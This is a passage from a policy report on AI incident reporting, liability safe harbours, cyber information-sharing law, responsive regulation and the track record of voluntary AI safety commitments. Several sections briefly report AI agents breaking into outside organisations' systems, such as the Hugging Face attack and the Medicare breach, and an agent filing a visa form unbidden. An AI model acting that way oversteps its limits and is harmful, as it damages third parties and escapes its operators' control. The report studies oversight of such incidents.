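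The demand, a statement by four officials, had little legal force of its own because only a statute, or a rule made under one, can create a general duty to report. Developers still had reason to listen, because one of the four, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can already act against companies that mislead consumers. The administration was also embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

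By November the Force was trying to reassure companies instead. At its meeting on 12 November, officials advised agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. They thought older standards for taking action against companies might be out of date and discourage firms from sharing important information. An unnamed official described the meeting to Bloomberg, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

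The official said the offer was meant for AI companies, but the administration's public statement, which CNA reported, mentioned critical infrastructure providers instead. The offer may cover both groups, but they have different claims to protection. A bank that reports an attack is usually the victim, while an AI developer may have caused the attack, so the government gives up more by promising not to pursue the developer.

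Neither version is a safe harbour yet, because a safe harbour is a legal promise and the Force gave only advice, which each agency can adopt or ignore. An agency that adopts the advice can hold back its own enforcement, but it cannot stop a victim from suing, a state from investigating or a European regulator from issuing a fine. The protection also lasts only twelve months, so a firm that reports a serious incident in October 2027 could still be in court over it after the protection has ended.

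Meanwhile, the Justice Department was preparing to enforce the law. A week before the Force's meeting, it announced a task force that will organise its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review. On 3 December the department issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance programmes, emphasising limits on automated authority, continuous monitoring and independent testing, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

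These policies could work together if prosecutors were more lenient with firms that monitor their agents and report promptly, and harsher with those that hide incidents. In the worked example above, that combination gets the firm to report. For now, developers face a demand with no stated penalty and have an offer of protection that no agency is bound to honour. Emil Michael, who is in charge of the reporting system, was still discussing its standards with companies in mid-November.

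The Force cannot take credit for the disclosures in the table either. OpenAI told Australia in September and Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October, both before Axios published the Force's demand. The law is more likely to have influenced OpenAI's report to the AI Office, because the EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents. But the Institute for Law & AI's title continues "If We're Lucky", so the institute evidently does not take such reports for granted.

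### The 2015 information-sharing act

Firms that warn others about an attack have had firmer legal protection since December 2015, when Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The act covers "cyber threat indicators", which are signs of an attack, such as the address of a server that sends out malicious software, and "defensive measures", which are ways to detect or block an attack.

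Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) and Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) set out the main protections:

- Firms are shielded from certain lawsuits over sharing this information or monitoring their own networks for threats.
- Competitors may exchange it without breaking antitrust law.
- A firm does not lose trade-secret protection or legal privilege by sharing it.
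- Members of the public cannot obtain it through freedom of information requests, and federal agencies face limits on how they may use it.

The act protects companies from liability for sharing information, but not for what the information reveals. OpenAI could send other companies the technical traces of an attack without fearing a lawsuit for sending them, but Hugging Face could still sue over the attack itself. The act probably would not cover much of a report about a model that filled in the wrong visa form, since no attacker or malicious code was involved.

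Congress gave the act a ten-year life and has since kept it going in short stretches.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act expires |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress restores it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expires again |
| 3 February 2026 | Trump signs a renewal until 30 September, backdated to the first expiry |
| September 2026 | Congress extends it until 11 December |

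Backdating protects firms that shared information during a gap, but a firm's lawyer in October 2025 could not have known that Congress would do it. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence. He told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that had not yet started sharing (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

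Both parties support a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His concern has little to do with malicious software, and his critics say he confuses the act with the agency that has the same initials. Industry groups warned in July that another lapse would also put Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, at risk, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

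The House has tried to bypass Paul by including an extension of the act to 2035 in its annual defence bill. Section 1706 would also add a definition of AI to the act, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November to support it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The bill has stalled in the Senate, partly over the war with Iran.

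On 3 December the act had eight days left before it expired. That day the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a vote on a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the parties were still negotiating and that the text might appear over the weekend. All three renewals so far have been part of spending bills, so if the defence bill fails, another short extension is the most likely way to avoid a lapse.

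### Warnings between rival developers

AI developers have good reason to warn each other about the attackers they ban. They do this mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. NIST's May 2026 workshop included a session dedicated to the Forum's information sharing.

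Information sharing raises antitrust concerns because these companies compete for the same customers. US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a meeting about safety could turn to prices or launch dates. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law. The 2015 act added a statutory exemption, but it expressly does not permit competitors to fix prices, divide up markets, or exchange customer lists or future competitive plans.

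The exemption covers some of the three subjects of the Forum's agreement more clearly than others. A description of an attacker's methods is close to what Congress meant to exempt. A vulnerability shared by several models probably qualifies too, provided the firms discuss only the flaw and the defence against it. The exemption is harder to apply to worrying capabilities, because a developer that tells its rivals what its unreleased model can do also reveals part of its business plan.

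Sharing users' names is also awkward. Sharing one attacker's account details with rivals seems defensible, but a long list of suspicious users starts to resemble a customer list, and some of those users will be innocent. An agreement to delay dangerous models until every firm had adequate safeguards would go well beyond sharing information. It might make people safer, but it would also restrict what competitors sell, and the 2015 act would not protect it.

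Daniel thinks the act's existing definitions could cover much of what AI firms need to share. He would still like Congress to add others, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Until then, members can reduce the risk by writing down what they may discuss, keeping sales staff out of the meetings and asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. If the act lapses on 11 December, they will lose the statutory exemption, but they could still argue that sharing threat information is lawful without it.

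Antitrust law does not convincingly excuse every failure to report. It has never stopped a developer from telling a victim, or the government, that an agent broke into the victim's systems. It also doesn't stop Forum members from using others' reports without sharing their own. Developers outside the Forum, including most of those that publish open-weight models, may receive no reports.

### Britain's bill and the US-China channel

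The British government plans to legislate on AI incidents. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. The original bill would require the operators it covers to give a first notice of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the amendments would cover identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, reducing AI risks across essential services, and properly reviewing serious incidents afterwards. Narayan also asked the AI Security Institute, the NCSC and the ministry responsible for cyber policy to develop ways to respond to and contain agents that go astray. Many details were unsettled when he spoke, so this was a statement of intent that put no new duty on any developer.

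Including near misses goes further than the 72-hour rule pending in Washington. It also makes the definition more important, because firms have to know which of their agents' many failed attempts the law requires them to report. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, said the law's success would depend on which organisations it covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident". He added that reporting rules need to come with monitoring of agents as they run, and cited the Medicare breach as an example of what happens without it.

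A British or American law would not help if an AI agent from one country attacked a network in another and the victim's government took the attack for a deliberate act. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Axios reported the agreement, which called for the next exchange by November. The Chinese government confirmed the dialogue the next day, calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

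In the first hours of an incident, a message through the channel explaining that an attack was an accident might prevent retaliation. But an official can send that message only after learning whose agent was responsible. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack to recognise that the agents were its own, and the State Department heard about the first visa application more than four months late.

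## Does cooperation need regulators with the power to punish?

Most American arrangements for cyber-capable AI depend on developers volunteering to take part and then keeping their promises. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) sets out the best-known theory of when a regulator can rely on such goodwill. It argues that a regulator should try persuasion first, and that persuasion works best when firms know the regulator could punish them.

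### Persuasion with a threat behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite picture a regulator's options as a pyramid. The base is advice and persuasion, which the regulator uses most often. Warnings come next, then fines, and the top is the loss of a licence or something equally severe. If a firm ignores persuasion, the regulator moves up a step, and it moves back down once the firm complies. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, calls this kind of regulator a "benign big gun" and stresses that it needs a range of smaller sanctions as well as a severe one.

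The theory rests partly on Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Some nursing homes made expensive improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, and their managers said this was because it was the law or because it was good for residents. Other firms cut corners whenever they could. Firms like these will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades, but a regulator that mostly punishes will insult the firms that comply willingly and spend its time in court.

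The political scientist John Scholz had already explained how this works for firms that care only about money. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on proper safeguards while the regulator trusts it. It could spend only $4 million this year by skimping on them. If the regulator finds out, it enforces the rules strictly the next year, which raises the developer's costs that year to $20 million, and then goes back to trusting the developer.

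Cutting corners saves the developer $6 million now and risks an extra $10 million later, so complying is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above 60%. If the chance is only 30%, the strict year would have to cost more than $30 million to make complying cheaper. If the regulator can't make the next year more expensive, the developer saves $6 million by cutting corners, however likely it is to be found out.

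For purely voluntary schemes, this predicts that responsible firms will keep their promises and that others will keep the easy ones. However, an earlier study by Braithwaite and Brent Fisse found that executives cared deeply about bad publicity even when it did not hurt profits. Exposure can therefore act as a punishment, but only if outsiders can see who broke a promise.

Evidence on how well responsive regulation works in practice is mixed. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) summarises a systematic review of 24 examples. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no clear difference or the result depended heavily on how officials applied it. Many of the studies looked at schemes less than five years old. This is weak support for such an influential theory, though the review does suggest that compliance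 suffers when an industry knows its regulator is lenient.

### How AI firms kept their earlier promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They judged each company on material it had published itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question, agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

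The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The results on sharing information come closest to testing the prediction about promises that are easy or hard to keep.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Take part in a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |
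| Share non-public information with governments | 2 of 16 |

All 16 companies passed the easiest test because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the hardest test, through their testing agreements with the institute.

The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. A stolen model would be as hard to control as an open-weight one. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks on the three questions, so the average could not be above 21%. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

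These scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company may protect its weights well without saying how. Wang and colleagues also could not tell what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the others, but the members may have been more safety-conscious to begin with. The pattern fits the prediction but doesn't prove it. Nobody has better data because the White House had set up no system to check whether the companies kept their promises.

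*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses what companies promise rather than what they do. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

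The criteria are deliberately demanding for AI companies, which have had only a few years to develop practices that airlines developed over decades. But a company that copied the best existing promise on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have promised far more without inventing anything.

On sharing information with governments and peers, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90%, Amazon 75% and Google DeepMind 50%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less. G42's score should be treated with some caution because SaferAI, which made the assessment, had helped write G42's framework. OpenAI scored only 10% because its framework mentions working with governments and industry bodies but does not specify what it would tell them. Yet Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI was one of two companies sharing non-public information with the US government,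 which is more than its framework promised.

Companies can also weaken voluntary promises. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but by August it had changed this to "may" in its framework. Google DeepMind's revised framework lets it take competitors' models into account when it decides whether a release adds too much risk. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, although it published its reasons at length. Six other companies promised at Seoul to publish a framework but did not, and the Seoul commitments carried no penalty for that.

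### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
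2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

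The accord still includes commitments that most signatories had not made before. The table shows how Stelling and colleagues scored the six companies' frameworks on the criteria closest to these commitments.

| Company | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
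| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Nvidia | 0% | – | 10% or less |

Even Anthropic's external reviews, the best in the group, covered only whether the company had followed its own procedures, not whether those procedures kept anyone safe.

The companies' December meeting with the Super Intelligence Force set firm dates for the auditors (31 December) and minimum controls (31 January), but only a target for the board committee. CNA reports that the companies also agreed to form the internal team by 31 December and to announce by then how they will put the controls in place.

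Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's business and allow the public to check them. The December dates make the accord more precise than the 2023 commitments, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. The accord does much less for public checking. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose an auditor it expects to be lenient, and two companies could pass audits that examined different things. Bill Wright of Everpure told MeriTalk that auditors would need records of how models changed and what they did after release. Everpure sells data storage and could profit from such record-keeping, but he is right that an auditor who sees only a summary can't check much.

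If a company misses a deadline, bad publicity is the most likely consequence. The accord mentions that its measures might become law, which gives the companies some reason to behave well in the meantime. American regulation has recovered quickly from a decline before. Ayres and Braithwaite recount that enforcement under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27% of its 1977 peak by 1982, but after a public backlash it exceeded that peak by 30% in 1984.

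But the federal government is currently pushing for self-regulation. Trump described the accord as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A developer that believed him would expect little penalty for falling behind.

### Powers that regulators have used

The European Union's powers look much more like the pyramid. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Stan (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), so a company with a turnover of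 €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

The Commission began near the bottom of the pyramid, with requests for information. It sent the first on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. In each request, the Commission has to set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

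The second set is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, because the companies that had ignored the informal talks received the formal demand. The first set seems to have followed a similar pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, but the AI Office decided these were not enough, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

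Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers those incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties chiefly concern models on the market, but an internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, and noted that a request is not a finding that a company broke the law. The requests may have produced better information than the companies volunteered, but there is no evidence yet that they have made any network safer.

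The Commission at least has a reputation for enforcing its rules. *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different digital law and is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself.

American powers are more scattered.

| Power | Who holds it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | European Commission | In use since August |
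| Fine a developer, restrict or withdraw a model | European Commission | No use announced |
| Fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework | California | Unclear what counts as a violation |
| Enforce the state's frontier AI law | New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Investigate companies that mislead consumers | Federal Trade Commission | Inquiry into AI developers under way |

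Illinois has also passed a law requiring audits, whereas the accord relies on promises. But states may lose these powers. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws they considered onerous, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework*. The order also started work on a federal disclosure standard that could override state rules.

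The FTC inquiry that Reuters reported at the end of September could give the accord some force that its text lacks. A company that advertised its commitment to an independent audit and then skipped it might have misled its customers, and the FTC could act on that without any new AI law. The FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered to those customers.

The federal government lacks the middle of the pyramid. It has persuasion at the bottom, and in June it showed that it could use export controls to shut down a developer's best models within hours, but it has few steps in between for a developer that files a late report or hires a weak auditor. A penalty as severe as June's is not a credible threat for a small breach, because everybody knows the government would be reluctant to use it. Officials also published no criteria, so other developers could not learn from the episode what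 to do differently.

Most countries have neither a market the size of the EU's nor the US government's control over exports. In *responsive regulation*, Braithwaite suggests that states too weak to punish a powerful corporation can increase the pressure on it by bringing in other organisations. For example, if an AI agent breached a small country's health portal, the government might publish what happened and ask larger regulators and the developer's customers to press the developer for answers.

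### Bank supervisors as a middle case

Bank supervisors spend much of their time in private discussion with firms they know well, but the banks also know that their supervisors can fine them or restrict their business. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve all oversee large banks in roughly this way.

Their most relevant tool for cyber-capable AI is a realistic attack that the supervisor oversees. The Bank of England introduced its version, CBEST, in 2014. It works as follows:

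1. The supervisor and the bank agree which important services to test, such as payments.
2. A specialist firm studies who would want to attack the bank and what methods they would use.
3. Testers imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its security team has to respond as it would to a real intrusion.
4. The bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the supervisor follows its progress.

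The European Central Bank helped develop a similar scheme called TIBER-EU. Since January 2025, EU law has required the most important financial firms to undergo such tests, normally every three years.

Banks accept these tests partly because they benefit from them and partly because refusing would be unwise. The tests also fill a gap in the research on AI attacks. UK AISI's hardest simulated network had nobody defending it, whereas a CBEST test shows whether a real security team notices an intruder. If the testers used the newest AI models, a supervisor could find out how well banks cope with attacks that use them. A test can't show how many real attacks the repairs prevent. The tests also require money and skilled staff, so a rural hospital could not simply copy them.

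Mythos drew financial authorities further into AI policy. The US Treasury took charge of Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, and Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board. Bank supervisors, however, mainly have authority over banks. They can tell a bank to patch its systems or reconsider a risky supplier, but they cannot normally order an AI developer to delay a model. As in the two-firm model of connected networks, a regulator with power over only one party can leave much of the risk with the other.

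### How a regulator can end up serving the industry

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public, and it can happen without bribery. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that the conditions that help cooperation, such as long relationships and officials with room to use their judgement, also make capture more likely.

Developers of cyber-capable AI can gain influence over the people who test it through jobs and access to models. Few people understand the most advanced models, and many of them work for developers. A government tester who hopes to join one of those companies next year has a reason not to annoy it. Testers also need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased closed model, so they might lose access to the next one if they write a harsh report. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a similar reason to be lenient.

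Firms can also shape the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft US testing framework, which the public has never seen. Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to set the standards that auditors use to judge them. Some of this is unavoidable because officials need to know whether a rule will work in practice, but a hospital or a consumer group could raise objections that no developer would.

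The FTC has a different conflict. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump gave that body the job of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology. An official responsible for keeping American developers ahead may hesitate to punish one. There is no evidence that Ferguson has hesitated, and the inquiry may prove tough.

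Ayres and Braithwaite's main safeguard is "tripartism", which gives public interest groups a formal role alongside the regulator and the firm. In its full form, a group sees the same information as the regulator, takes part in negotiations and can go to court if the regulator fails to act. A firm then has to win over both the group and the regulator.

Secrecy makes tripartism hard for cyber-capable AI. No government will hand working exploits to a campaign group, although it could give a few outside experts security clearance or release details once a flaw is fixed. Ayres and Braithwaite support tripartism mainly with game theory, and the later review found that in practice outside groups tend to report violations that are easy to see, even when hidden ones are more dangerous. An outside group would spot a document missing from a developer's website more easily than a badly monitored agent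 inside the company.

Publishing results is simpler. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Wang and colleagues describe a study which found that a similar index of technology and telecoms companies gave campaigners useful information. This is some evidence that publicity helps critics, but weaker evidence that it makes companies safer. The Commission's testing facilities would reduce the dependence on developers' data more directly, provided the Commission can hire people to run them. Rules that make officials wait before joining a developer could reduce the conflict of interest over jobs, but they might also deter the specialists that a testing body most needs.

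### Does punishment make firms hide things?

The main objection to giving regulators more power is that frightened firms will tell them less. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that mostly punitive enforcement leads an industry to resist, with firms looking for loopholes and officials writing ever more detailed rules to close them. The review of later studies likewise found that formal escalation can backfire, particularly with firms that already distrust the regulator. In Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020), Braithwaite attributes the theory's influence to its recognition that punishment and persuasion each sometimes work and sometimes backfire.

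Losing a developer's goodwill would make incidents harder to investigate. An inspector who wants to know why an AI agent attacked someone needs the developer's logs and help from its engineers, and a hostile company can delay both.

But leniency hasn't produced much openness either. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, while American policy relied on voluntary reporting. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to such delays. If so, removing regulators' fines would not have solved the problem, and a safe harbour might have helped more.

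Fines can also change what firms are willing to promise. Under California's law, a developer that promises to notify the authorities immediately could be fined for taking two days. It could avoid most of that risk by saying only that it "may" notify them. The law could therefore encourage the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks. The law can't explain xAI's change of wording, which came a month before the governor signed it.

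Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal for "enforced self-regulation" addresses this problem by requiring a public body to approve the rules a firm writes for itself before enforcing them. The body can send back a rule that commits the firm to nothing. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, partly follows this model. Companies that use the code to show they comply with the AI Act must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

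Whom a regulator punishes first may matter as much as the size of the fine. If the Commission's first large fine went to a developer that had promptly reported an accident, other developers would conclude that they should keep quiet. Fining a developer for a misleading answer to an information request would give other developers a reason to be honest.

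## What is the record of public-private cooperation in cybersecurity?

The United States has relied on voluntary cooperation in cybersecurity since the late 1990s. Official figures on these schemes are mostly counts of members and messages, and rarely of attacks stopped or machines repaired, so a scheme can appear active without protecting anyone.

### Banks and water companies

In 1998 President Clinton issued a directive that encouraged critical industries to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Financial firms founded theirs, FS-ISAC, the following year. A member under attack can send the center technical details, anonymously if it prefers. The center's analysts check the details and warn the other members.

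The best-known test of FS-ISAC came in 2012 and 2013, when attackers whom US prosecutors later linked to Iran flooded dozens of American banks' websites with traffic. The attacks came in waves, so the first victims could tell other banks what to expect. Customers still could not reach some sites. The episode is good evidence that rival banks will help one another in an emergency, but nobody knows how much worse the outages would have been without that help.

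Banks had several reasons to make FS-ISAC work. Large banks employ people who can act on a warning, and all banks depend on the same payment systems. In 2014 federal bank supervisors recommended joining. A bank could still decline, but it could expect an examiner to ask why, which is close to the persuasion that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

Water companies have an ISAC too, but far fewer of them use it. Only a small minority of the United States' roughly 50,000 community water systems belong to WaterISAC, and larger utilities are more likely to join. Most systems are small, and a small town's water department may have nobody to read a security bulletin, let alone act on it. It also has less to fear from a breach elsewhere, because its network has fewer links to other water companies than a bank's has to other banks. An industry that copies FS-ISAC's structure is unlikely to get the same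 results if its companies lack the money and shared exposure of FS-ISAC's members.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016. The free service sends threat indicators, such as the addresses of malicious servers, straight from one organisation's computers to another's. Its participants include federal agencies, local governments, companies, ISACs and foreign partners.

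The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these yearly figures.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

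The number of indicators shared through AIS fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. According to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS. The part of AIS reserved for federal agencies shrank from 9.5 million indicators in 2021 to 0.4 million in 2022, while the rest of the service stayed at about 0.4 million.

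The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single contributor, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one, more than 4 million in each. Without it, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million, less than a fifth of the 2020 figure. The yearly totals therefore mostly reflect whether one very large supplier was connected. This is roughly what one would expect from Gordon and colleagues' work on free-riding, since most participants collect far more than they contribute.

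The loss of participants is more worrying because it can't be blamed on one agency. The number of private and other non-federal participants fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024, and the number of federal participants fell from 52 to 18. The inspector general attributed the decline to poor outreach. CISA paused its efforts to promote AIS in May 2022 without explanation and never launched a planned online marketplace for the service. One major organisation discovered AIS only through its own research.

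The pause cannot explain the largest drop, though, because half of the participants had already left in 2021. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) had also warned CISA while participation was still growing, recommending that it hire staff to improve training and outreach. Two years later, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information.

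Poor quality may also have driven participants away. An indicator is useful only briefly because an attacker can change servers in minutes, and an address without context doesn't tell a defender what to look for. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) collects complaints from seven parts of the government. Commerce Department officials found that many AIS indicators lacked enough context to show whether they were still relevant. The Treasury's security operations centre received some information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active, and chose to get indicators from an outside aggregator instead of AIS. Energy Department officials described "information-sharing fatigue" among companies that received too many indicators.

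Justice Department officials reported that some companies still feared that sharing information would hurt their business, attract regulators or raise antitrust problems. The antitrust fear persisted even though the 2015 information-sharing act had given companies an antitrust exemption most of a decade earlier.

Despite these complaints, the inspectors general concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024 and that most agencies shared in a "timely and adequate" way. They mainly checked whether agencies had met the 2015 act's requirements, such as having suitable policies and classifying information properly, which an agency can do without stopping an attack.

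The strongest evidence for AIS comes from participants who told the DHS Office of Inspector General that it was useful and effective. But only 10 of the 135 organisations the inspector general approached gave feedback, and none of the ten was a federal agency. Organisations that had left AIS because it was no use to them were unlikely to be among the ten.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants. ISACs can pass indicators on to their members, so the cost per organisation that benefits is lower. The total, about $12 million a year, is more than the lower estimate of the annual budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CISA agreed to evaluate whether AIS was worth keeping and set itself a deadline of 30 June 2026.

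### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in August 2021 so that staff at agencies and large technology companies could talk directly as they planned and responded together. Its first big test came that December, when researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of Java programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take control of a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text.

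Many organisations did not know whether they had Log4j, because it was built into products they had bought. CISA used the JCDC to exchange information with security and technology companies, and it published a shared list of affected products. Such a list saves thousands of organisations from each having to ask the same suppliers whether their products are affected.

In 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and industry experts, examined the response to the flaw in Log4j. The board knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and thought attackers had used the flaw less than many experts expected. It also warned that vulnerable copies could remain in use for a decade or longer. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

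The JCDC deserves some credit for getting consistent advice out quickly. Whether it also helped keep serious attacks rare is less clear, because volunteers wrote the patch, thousands of organisations installed it, and attackers may have had easier options. The board's finding does not separate these causes.

Several JCDC members complained about it anonymously to the press, and CISA's advisory committee then voted for changes to the JCDC's goals, membership criteria and operating standards, according to The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*. If members had to ask for clearer goals, they probably could not tell whether the JCDC was meeting them. A larger membership brings in more information but makes it harder for companies to speak freely about their own weaknesses. The JCDC did its best-known work in an emergency, when everyone agreed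 on the task.

### The fight against Conficker

In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began spreading between Windows computers without any action by their owners. Microsoft had published a patch four weeks earlier, but one security firm estimated that 30% of Windows machines still lacked it in January. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which DHS commissioned, reconstructs the response from interviews with 15 of the people involved.

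The worm linked infected computers into a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker can control from a distance. It worked as follows:

1. Each day, the worm used a formula to generate 250 internet domain names.
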